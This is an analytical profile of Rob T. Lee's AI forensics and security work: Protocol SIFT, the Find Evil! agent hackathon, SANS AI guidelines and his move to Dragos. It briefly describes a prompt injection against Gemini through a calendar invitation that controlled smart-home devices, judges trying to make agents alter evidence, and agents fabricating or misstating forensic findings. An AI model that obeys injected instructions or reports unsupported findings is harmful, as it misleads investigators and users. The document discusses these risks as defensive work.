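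Conference Intel also reports that the analysis was 100 percent accurate on a machine Lee had compromised himself. That claim rests on Conference Intel's automated summary. SANS's announcements repeat the time but give no accuracy score. Lee's abstract for the talk, *I Gave Claude Code R00t on the DFIR SIFT Workstation*, promised that the audience would see it work, "Mostly", which doesn't contradict a perfect result on one machine.

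Even if the claim is true, one case with a known answer proves fairly little. Lee knew what he had done to the machine, so he could recognise a missed trace or an invented one. But an agent that solved only half of such cases would still pass a single test half the time. The person who stages a break-in may also unintentionally choose traces that the tools find easily. And testing the agent only on a compromised machine doesn't measure how often it would report an intrusion on a clean one.

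SANS Institute warns in its overview of Protocol SIFT, and again on its download page, that the system "is not admissible in court" and that nobody has validated it for forensic soundness or for criminal or civil proceedings. Lee's article is much less cautious and has the phrase "court-admissible evidence" in its subtitle. The warning is the better guide to what the system is ready for, since it covers the work SANS still has to do, including formal validation and peer scrutiny.

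### Hallucination and one entrant's remedy

Protocol SIFT's main fault is that its model makes claims the evidence doesn't support. The hackathon's organisers write in their brief that the system works but "also hallucinates more than we'd like".

The entrant vinayvobbili attributed much of this to how the agent reads tool output. A forensic tool may return 50,000 lines of text, and a model that picks out suspicious addresses by reading through them can miscopy one, turning a final 5 into 50, or mislabel an ordinary Windows program as malware. A responder might then block the wrong machine.

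The entry, find-evil, has a conventional program called an extractor read each tool's raw output. The agent passes the output to the extractor, which uses fixed rules to find and return internet addresses, domain names and similar details. The agent then compares these with its own findings, corrects values it copied wrongly, flags any findings the extractor did not return and adds any details it had missed.

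The agent examined a compromised machine from SANS's sample data and at first reported that the intruder's software had no contact with outside systems, because the list of network connections showed only internal addresses. One of those addresses belonged to a proxy, a machine that forwards traffic to the internet. The agent withdrew its conclusion after the extractor found an outside domain in a command the intruder had run.

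In the same test, the method did not help establish which evidence mattered. The extractor found 15 suspicious domains in the machine's memory, all of them really there, but 14 came from spam email, and tying the other to the intrusion took further judgement. On a clean machine from the same data, the agent examined four alarming traces and correctly dismissed them, including a driver from F-Response, remote inspection software once given to FOR508 students. Two machines are too few to estimate an error rate, and vinayvobbili had yet to measure how often the agent hallucinated with and without the extractor.

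### The Find Evil! hackathon

Find Evil! ran from 15 April to 15 June 2026, with free entry and more than $22,000 in prizes. Entrants had to turn Protocol SIFT into "a fully autonomous incident response agent". This goal seems to conflict with SANS's overview, which describes the AI as a constrained assistant and leaves all validation and interpretation to a person. Entrants had to submit their code, a demonstration, logs linking every finding to the tool that produced it, and a report on their agent's mistakes.

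SANS counted 4,413 registered entrants, 291 submissions and 123 finalists. Ninety practitioners made 1,775 evaluations, about 14 per finalist. According to SANS Institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone*, judges first ran the agents on case data, then tried to make the agents alter evidence, and finally reran the finalists on evidence the teams had not seen. SANS announced the results on 27 August.

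*The Speed Problem*, a copy of the competition page, sets out six criteria:

- how well the agent planned its work and corrected itself, which also served as the tiebreaker
- whether its findings were correct, and whether it separated confirmed facts from inferences
- how much evidence it could handle, and in what depth
- whether its code enforced the limits on its behaviour or merely instructed the model to respect them
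- whether a judge could trace each finding to its source
- whether another practitioner could install and extend it

Accuracy was one of six considerations, so a high place doesn't necessarily mean a low error rate. SANS Institute (2026) acknowledged that no rubric existed for grading an autonomous investigation, so judges devised their own checks, and several wrote software to run them. That probably made the testing more thorough, but it also makes the results harder to compare. The panel was not fully independent, since it included Lee and other SANS staff and teachers alongside outside practitioners.

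Caleb Evans, an AI engineer with no security background, won with Mulder. It first catalogues the evidence, then runs the relevant tools and compares what it finds across machines. Before writing its report, it goes through an "Alternative Narrative" phase, in which it looks for evidence against its own account and for tools it should have used. The model can only call approved functions, not type arbitrary commands, and every finding must cite an entry in the log of those calls. The software rejects any finding that cites an entry that doesn't exist.

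That check stops the model from citing a tool run that never happened. It can't establish that the output of a real run supports the conclusion. PyPI's *mulder*, the page from which users install the program, gives a useful measure of the difference. Evans ran Mulder three times with each of several models on a practice case from NIST, the American standards agency, which publishes the answers to 20 questions about it. These are the median results for the three models he recommends:

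| Model | Stated the exact fact | Found at least related evidence | Contradicted the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 95% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 90% | 20% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 75% | 20% |

With the best model, Mulder found something relevant to 19 of the 20 questions but gave the exact serial number, filename or time for only nine. Each run took a little over an hour. These results would give an investigator a very helpful start but would make a poor final report. Mulder's true accuracy may be lower, because the answers are public and the models could have seen them in training. Luke Pearson, a hackathon judge, ran Mulder on a different disk and reported that it found 119 of 143 traces of compromise, or 83 percent.

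These results weaken SANS's claim that the finalists had "effectively ruled out" fabrication. The finalists may have stopped agents from inventing sources, but Mulder still makes false statements that cite real sources.

TRUDI, by Trinity Harrison, an incident responder who had little experience of AI, took second place. The agent investigates by building chains of cause and effect, such as a stolen password that led to a logon and then to a new program. More than 15 checks on the server limit what it can do or record. In a test involving eight machines, the briefing contained planted false clues. TRUDI searched for them, found nothing, and reported on its 54th tool call that the briefing was wrong. This is impressive because a model can easily accept what its user tells it. However, SANS gives no error rate for TRUDI.

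The fifth-placed entry, Protocol SIFT++, shows that a perfect score on one case can mean little. It made no errors on a public practice case, but when a judge reran it on other work, it withdrew its earlier confirmation of a rootkit (malware that hides itself). Its first agent had confidently mistaken a quirk of the analysis for an infection, and its second agent, the "Skeptic", which exists to catch such mistakes, caught the error.

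### Who checks the agent

Practitioners outside SANS see the same strengths and the same danger. In *Using Claude Code or Codex for Forensic Investigation and Cyber Incident Response*, shavvheen found that such agents speed up building timelines, reviewing evidence and writing reports, but that vague instructions can lead to confident conclusions without support. Sotonye Abam, one of the judges, thought the strongest entries showed where each finding came from and tried to disprove it before a person relied on it. A reader of Lee's article warned that sending a client's logs to an AI company may expose confidential information.

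Lee accepts the point about validation, and warns in his article that his safeguards reduce hallucination without eliminating it and that an examiner must still compare the agent's summary with the raw output. After the hackathon he went further and said the question "was never" whether the agent was fast, but whether a responder would act on its findings at two in the morning. Trust is the better question, but speed had been his main argument in April, when he called for "matching AI speed with AI speed".

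SANS has also backed two frameworks for using AI in forensics and incident response, both requiring human oversight, according to Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, September 02 2026* (2026). The agent's time of 14 minutes and 27 seconds covers only the work up to delivering its analysis, not the time a person would need to check it. If an examiner then needs a day to confirm the findings, most of the advantage over a one-day manual examination disappears. Lee asks how investigators can keep their work forensically sound once agents check evidence faster than people can follow, and says he doesn't have an answer.

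## AI guidance and policy at SANS, and the move to Dragos

Lee's first executive job at SANS, from about 2021, was running its teaching. An older SANS Institute biography lists him as curriculum director and head of faculty. By early 2025, when Modus Create interviewed him, he was chief of research and still head of faculty. On 1 July 2025, SANS Institute's *SANS and OWASP Join Forces to Standardize AI Security Controls* (2025) listed him only as Chief of Research. By 11 September, he was also Chief AI Officer, according to MEA Tech Watch's *SANS Secure AI Blueprint Provides the Roadmap Leaders Need to Adopt AI* (2025). Press releases often shorten titles, so he may have become Chief AI Officer slightly earlier than these dates suggest.

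In the AI role, he advised boards, security chiefs and government leaders on adopting and defending AI, according to his SANS biography. Cyber Magazine reports that he also led research on "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. Much of his advice starts from the view that when a company delays adopting AI, its staff use unvetted tools anyway. The notes to Bytes, Bits & Brilliance's *AI, Audacity & the Future of Cyber Careers with Rob T. Lee* describe the alternative to delaying as moving from a "framework of no" to a thoughtful "default yes".

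### The Critical AI Security Guidelines

SANS circulated a draft of its main technical advice in April 2025. SANS Institute's *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.1* (2025) had six categories: access, data, deployment, inference (the model in use), monitoring and governance. By December, Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3*, had rearranged them into eight:

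- conventional security, such as permissions for models and their data
- data minimisation, or giving a model only the data it needs
- the supply chain of outside models, datasets and hosting companies
- engineering controls that developers apply while building a model
- limits on what a model may do
- the handling of inputs and outputs, including filters for malicious prompts
- monitoring
- governance, risk and compliance

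Version 1.3 of the Guidelines lists Lee among 24 contributing authors, in alphabetical order, from companies such as SAP, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks. His SANS biography says he led the development, which may well be right. RSA Conference says he "authored" the Guidelines, which gives him too much credit.

One of the more useful controls that Abugharbia and colleagues recommend is to check permissions in the search system that fetches files for the model. Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers questions from internal files, including payroll records that only some staff may read. If the model can access every file and is instructed to keep salaries private, a persistent user may still get it to reveal them. With the permission check in the search system, when an employee without payroll access asks about a colleague's salary, the search returns no payroll file, so the model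 has no salary data to disclose.

They call the principle "zero model trust", which means assuming that any model can fail and enforcing the important limits outside the model. The judges of SANS's Find Evil! hackathon applied the same idea when they asked whether an agent's code enforced its limits.

The Guidelines' advice against giving one agent several tools is harder to reconcile with Lee's own work, because Protocol SIFT exists to let one agent run many forensic tools. The rule probably suits a customer-service agent better than a forensic one. Abugharbia and colleagues also write that "the bigger risk" is insisting that an organisation won't use AI, because staff can easily evade a ban and most business software now contains AI. That is a good argument for allowing AI under rules, but it doesn't show that every use is safer than going without.

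### Did the Guidelines shape the EU AI Act?

RSA Conference says the Guidelines "inform EU AI Act implementation" through a partnership with OWASP, a software security nonprofit. OWASP's AI Exchange publishes free guidance on protecting AI systems. SANS has made stronger claims. Lee writes in *Own AI Securely with SANS* that the joint work has already informed "draft annexes" of the Act. SANS Institute's *SANS Defines the Standards* says that SANS content was "adopted into" the Act and that more than 40 pages of it are in the Act's security standards.

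The partnership between SANS and OWASP can't have shaped the Act itself, which dates from August 2024, eleven months before they announced it. They could still influence *prEN 18282*, a technical standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems that the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC are writing to support the Act. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. This one was still a draft when it went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027.

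OWASP has a good claim to have shaped that draft. Rob van der Veer founded the AI Exchange and also belonged to the working group. In February 2025 he told OWASP's board that the AI Exchange's material had gone into the standard and that the working group had approved it for consultation (Van der Veer, 2025, *OWASP's role in standardization*). This was almost five months before the partnership, so the 40 pages are probably mostly OWASP's.

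SANS itself appears to have contributed little. The OWASP AI Exchange credits 83 contributors but lists only one under SANS, for "various input regarding GenAI". It also credits Chris Cochran, whom the Guidelines list under SANS, but gives no employer for him. Lee isn't credited. Neither SANS contributor is named among the people who reviewed the draft standard in summer 2026. The clearest influence ran from OWASP to SANS, since version 1.3 of the Guidelines follows OWASP's structure. It's fair to say that SANS works with a group that helped write the draft.

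### The Blueprint and the 2026 briefing

*Own AI Securely with SANS* sets out the Secure AI Blueprint, which lists Lee as its sole author. The blueprint divides the work of adopting AI among three groups of people.

"Protect AI" is for security and engineering teams. Lee's example is an attack on Google's Gemini assistant in which a calendar invitation contained hidden instructions. Gemini read the invitation during normal use and followed the instructions to operate smart-home appliances. The user had done nothing wrong, so training users would not have helped much. Lee recommends strict access controls, checks on inputs and constant monitoring.

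"Utilize AI" is for the defenders who watch an organisation's networks. An analyst who gets an alert usually has to look up the machine, its user and any known threats in separate systems. Lee suggests that a language model collect this into one summary, leaving the analyst to decide what to do. He cites a SANS survey in which 42 percent of security operations centres used machine-learning tools as supplied, without fitting them into their procedures. Generative AI tools scored only 2 out of 4 for satisfaction in the same survey. Lee takes this as a reason for better training, though it could also mean the tools weren't very good.

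The "Govern AI" track is for executives. Lee wants companies to keep an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of every model, dataset and connection they use. If a supplier discovers that someone has tampered with a model, the company can use the inventory to find which of its products contain it. Lee's table of regulations in this track mistakenly gives an enactment date for California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which the governor vetoed in September 2024.

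The Blueprint also advertises SANS courses. SANS matched the three tracks to 14 of them, and each part ends by recommending some. The advice may still be sound, and a company could follow some of it, such as keeping an inventory of its models, without buying a course.

Lee co-authored "The AI Vulnerability Storm: Building a Mythos-Ready Security Program", a much larger joint effort that SANS Institute (2026) published on 14 April with the Cloud Security Alliance, the [un]prompted conference and another OWASP project. Mythos is an Anthropic model whose release the company restricted in April 2026 because of its ability to hack. More than 60 people contributed to the briefing and over 250 security chiefs reviewed it, all in a single weekend. It contains a register of risks, 11 priority actions and a framework for briefing a board.

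The briefing is about how quickly attackers can exploit newly found software flaws. A company can usually install a fix first if attackers need weeks to build a working attack, but if AI cuts that to hours, the company has to find the flaw before they do. Lee told Cyber Magazine that the first priority was therefore to have AI agents check one's own code for flaws. This works best for companies that write their own software and have people free to repair it. A hospital that buys its software still has to wait for the supplier to fix it.

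Lee also co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), about the July break-in by OpenAI models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The post-mortem advises defenders to test an openly downloadable model in advance because commercial models may refuse to analyse attack data. In his summary for SANS Institute, Lee also recommends planting fake passwords and systems to expose intruders, and rebuilding machines from clean copies when an AI attacker has left false traces.

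### AI in the hands of attackers

Lee calls AI "the great leveler". He told We're In! in 2025 that a state's hacking operation used to need hundreds of people to build tools and run attacks, and that one or two people with AI might soon do comparable damage. He worries most about power grids. A state that can attack a grid usually holds back because the victim might identify it and treat the attack as an act of war, but a small group of activists may have less to lose.

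His new employer has published the best evidence against this. Robert M. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, describes two groups that target industrial systems. KAMACITE spent months mapping how American infrastructure controls its physical processes. ELECTRUM attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 and has spent a decade improving its methods there. If experienced teams need that long, writing malicious code was probably never the main obstacle. Attackers also have to learn how a particular plant works, and AI may help less with that.

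Rob T. Lee said that such an attack was only "theoretically possible" and hadn't happened. AI did most of the work in the Claude espionage campaign but, as Lee notes, it was working for a state-sponsored group. His argument is convincing for ordinary office networks but much more speculative for power grids.

In early 2025, Lee told Modus Create that phishing had accounted for 70 percent of intrusions until a year earlier, and that "almost 60%" were now zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker has no fix for yet. He said this was because attackers had begun using AI to search source code for flaws. He named no source for either percentage and didn't say whose intrusions he was counting, so the figures don't strengthen his case as they stand. On We're In! a few months later, he described the direct evidence of AI-run intrusions as anecdotal.

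Lee believes that commercial competition weakens the safeguards in AI models. He told We're In! that he and his colleagues had compared two OpenAI models, which he called GPT 4.0 and 4.1, and found that the newer one lacked guardrails the older one had. The newer model wrote deceptive emails even when their requests contained phrases like "be as evil as possible". He blamed the rush to release models and satisfy investors, which left too little time for testing, and didn't think OpenAI had removed the guardrails on purpose.

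The comparison shows at most that one model refused less than another. It doesn't show why, and Lee didn't say how many requests each model refused. In the same interview, he praised OpenAI for finding and banning accounts that foreign hackers were using, a safeguard the company maintained under the same competition. Lee's concern about rushed testing is reasonable, but a model that refuses more isn't always safer, as the responders at Hugging Face learned when commercial models wouldn't help them.

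### A legal safe harbour for defenders

In the October 2025 white paper *From Asymmetry to Parity*, Lee (2025) proposes a safe harbour for defenders who use AI and personal data to protect networks. It would protect them from liability if they met certain conditions. He complains that defenders have to stop and consult privacy law while criminals ignore it.

In *5 Steps to Build Safe Harbor for AI-Driven Cyber Defense*, Lee argues that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU AI Act and the California Consumer Privacy Act slow defenders down. His example is a ransomware attack that locks a hospital's systems at 2 a.m. The response team needs to compare login records from three continents before the next shift begins, but these records are personal data, and the law restricts sending them across borders. He says he has seen teams take analysts off a live investigation to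 check data-transfer agreements.

He proposes narrow exceptions that outsiders can audit. In Europe, he would move the GDPR's recognition of cybersecurity as a legitimate purpose from its preamble into the binding text. In the United States, he would extend the liability protection in a 2015 law on sharing threat information, and add a "defense of networks" clause to any future federal privacy law. Industry bodies would write a standard for handling data safely, and companies whose AI defences met it would get the protection. He also wants regulators to supervise trials of defensive AI, and the EU and the United States to agree on what counts as a valid security purpose.

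The GDPR may obstruct defenders less than Lee suggests. Its binding text already allows companies to process personal data for a "legitimate interest", and the preamble names network security as one. Moving those words into the binding text would make lawyers more confident, but it wouldn't settle the cross-border transfers in his hospital example. For those, he relies on the agreement between the EU and the United States, which is probably the hardest of his steps to achieve.

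Besides legal limits, defenders face problems that a safe harbour wouldn't help with. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cyberattacks, warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI across all their systems, while an attacker only needs to pay for it against one weak point. It also lists technical reliability among the defenders' problems.

Ordinary people could lose some privacy under the plan. Login records show when and where someone works, and an AI that looks for phishing may have to read private email. A company could collect this data for security and later be tempted to use it to monitor its staff. The liability shield might also leave an employee with nobody to sue if a certified system wrongly flagged them as an intruder or leaked the records it had gathered. The companies that benefit would also have a large part in writing the standard.

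Lee accepts that privacy protections matter, and wants data protection authorities to help write the rules for the supervised trials. *5 Steps* does not specify who would audit the exceptions or when companies would have to delete the data. His best evidence of harm is that domain investigations went from taking hours to taking weeks after public records of website owners disappeared. Measurements of such delays in real incidents would strengthen his case considerably, and he asks defenders to collect them.

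### Skilled people and changing jobs

Lee told Modus Create that companies were buying automation instead of investing in people. He said some treat security as repeatable tasks that anyone can learn in weeks, which he compared to reducing neurosurgery to cutting and stitching. In his view, AI without skilled people to direct it mostly helps attackers.

That seems to conflict with his later warning to Cyber Magazine that skill without AI agents is not enough, but the two statements are compatible if defenders need both, which seems to be his view. SANS sells training, so he had a professional reason to stress skill. The result of Find Evil! doesn't necessarily contradict that emphasis. The winner, Caleb Evans, had no security background, but he won by building a tool, and somebody still has to notice when its reports are wrong. Lee hasn't explained how beginners will acquire that judgement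 if agents take over the routine work on which people used to learn.

He told We're In! that AI would change everything "for the better" and that people would move to new kinds of jobs. His example was personal training, now an ordinary occupation. Earlier generations would have found it absurd to pay someone to count while they lifted heavy things.

That shows that new jobs can appear where nobody expects them, but not that the people who lose the old jobs will get them or that they will pay as well. If AI lets one or two people do the work of hundreds, as Lee argues it does for attackers, employers can also use it to cut staff. The Blueprint describes eight new roles in AI security, such as "AI SOC Orchestrator", with labels like "strong demand" but no vacancy figures. It lists SANS courses for most of the roles.

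### The move to Dragos

At Dragos, Lee reports to Robert M. Lee. His main duty is to advise customers and their executives on using and securing AI in operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical processes. He will also bring knowledge of OT to companies that develop AI, lead research, and advise Dragos's staff on their own use of AI. The two men scheduled a joint webinar on AI in OT for 23 November 2026.

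The SANS Technology Institute, SANS's college, still lists Lee as a professor, on a page that describes him as the former Chief AI Officer.

In the Dragos announcement he argues that people have to work out the rules for AI first in OT. On an office network, he says, they can let an agent make a mistake "and roll it back", but at a water plant they can't. If an agent sets a chemical dose too high, an engineer can restore the old setting in seconds, but the water that has already left the plant still contains too much of the chemical. Operators therefore have to decide beforehand what a model may touch, where it must show its work and when a person must be involved.

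The contrast with offices is too sharp, because some office mistakes can't be undone either, such as an agent sending customers' records to a stranger. Lee's questions are therefore worth asking in offices too. They are harder to reconcile with his earlier advice. A "default yes" may be sensible for an office that wants to discourage shadow AI, but it would be a dangerous starting point for software that controls a water supply.

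Robert M. Lee reports that early adopters have already put AI into the systems that control physical processes, and that some are considering agents for solar farms, wind farms and mines. Pressure from boards and investors is shortening the time for testing. He wants operators to test AI as strictly as any other control system, record enough data to explain a failure, and stay able to run the plant without AI. Dragos sells the monitoring needed to record that data. Being able to run without AI is the closest a water plant can come to a rollback, since it lets the staff take over before a bad decision does more harm.
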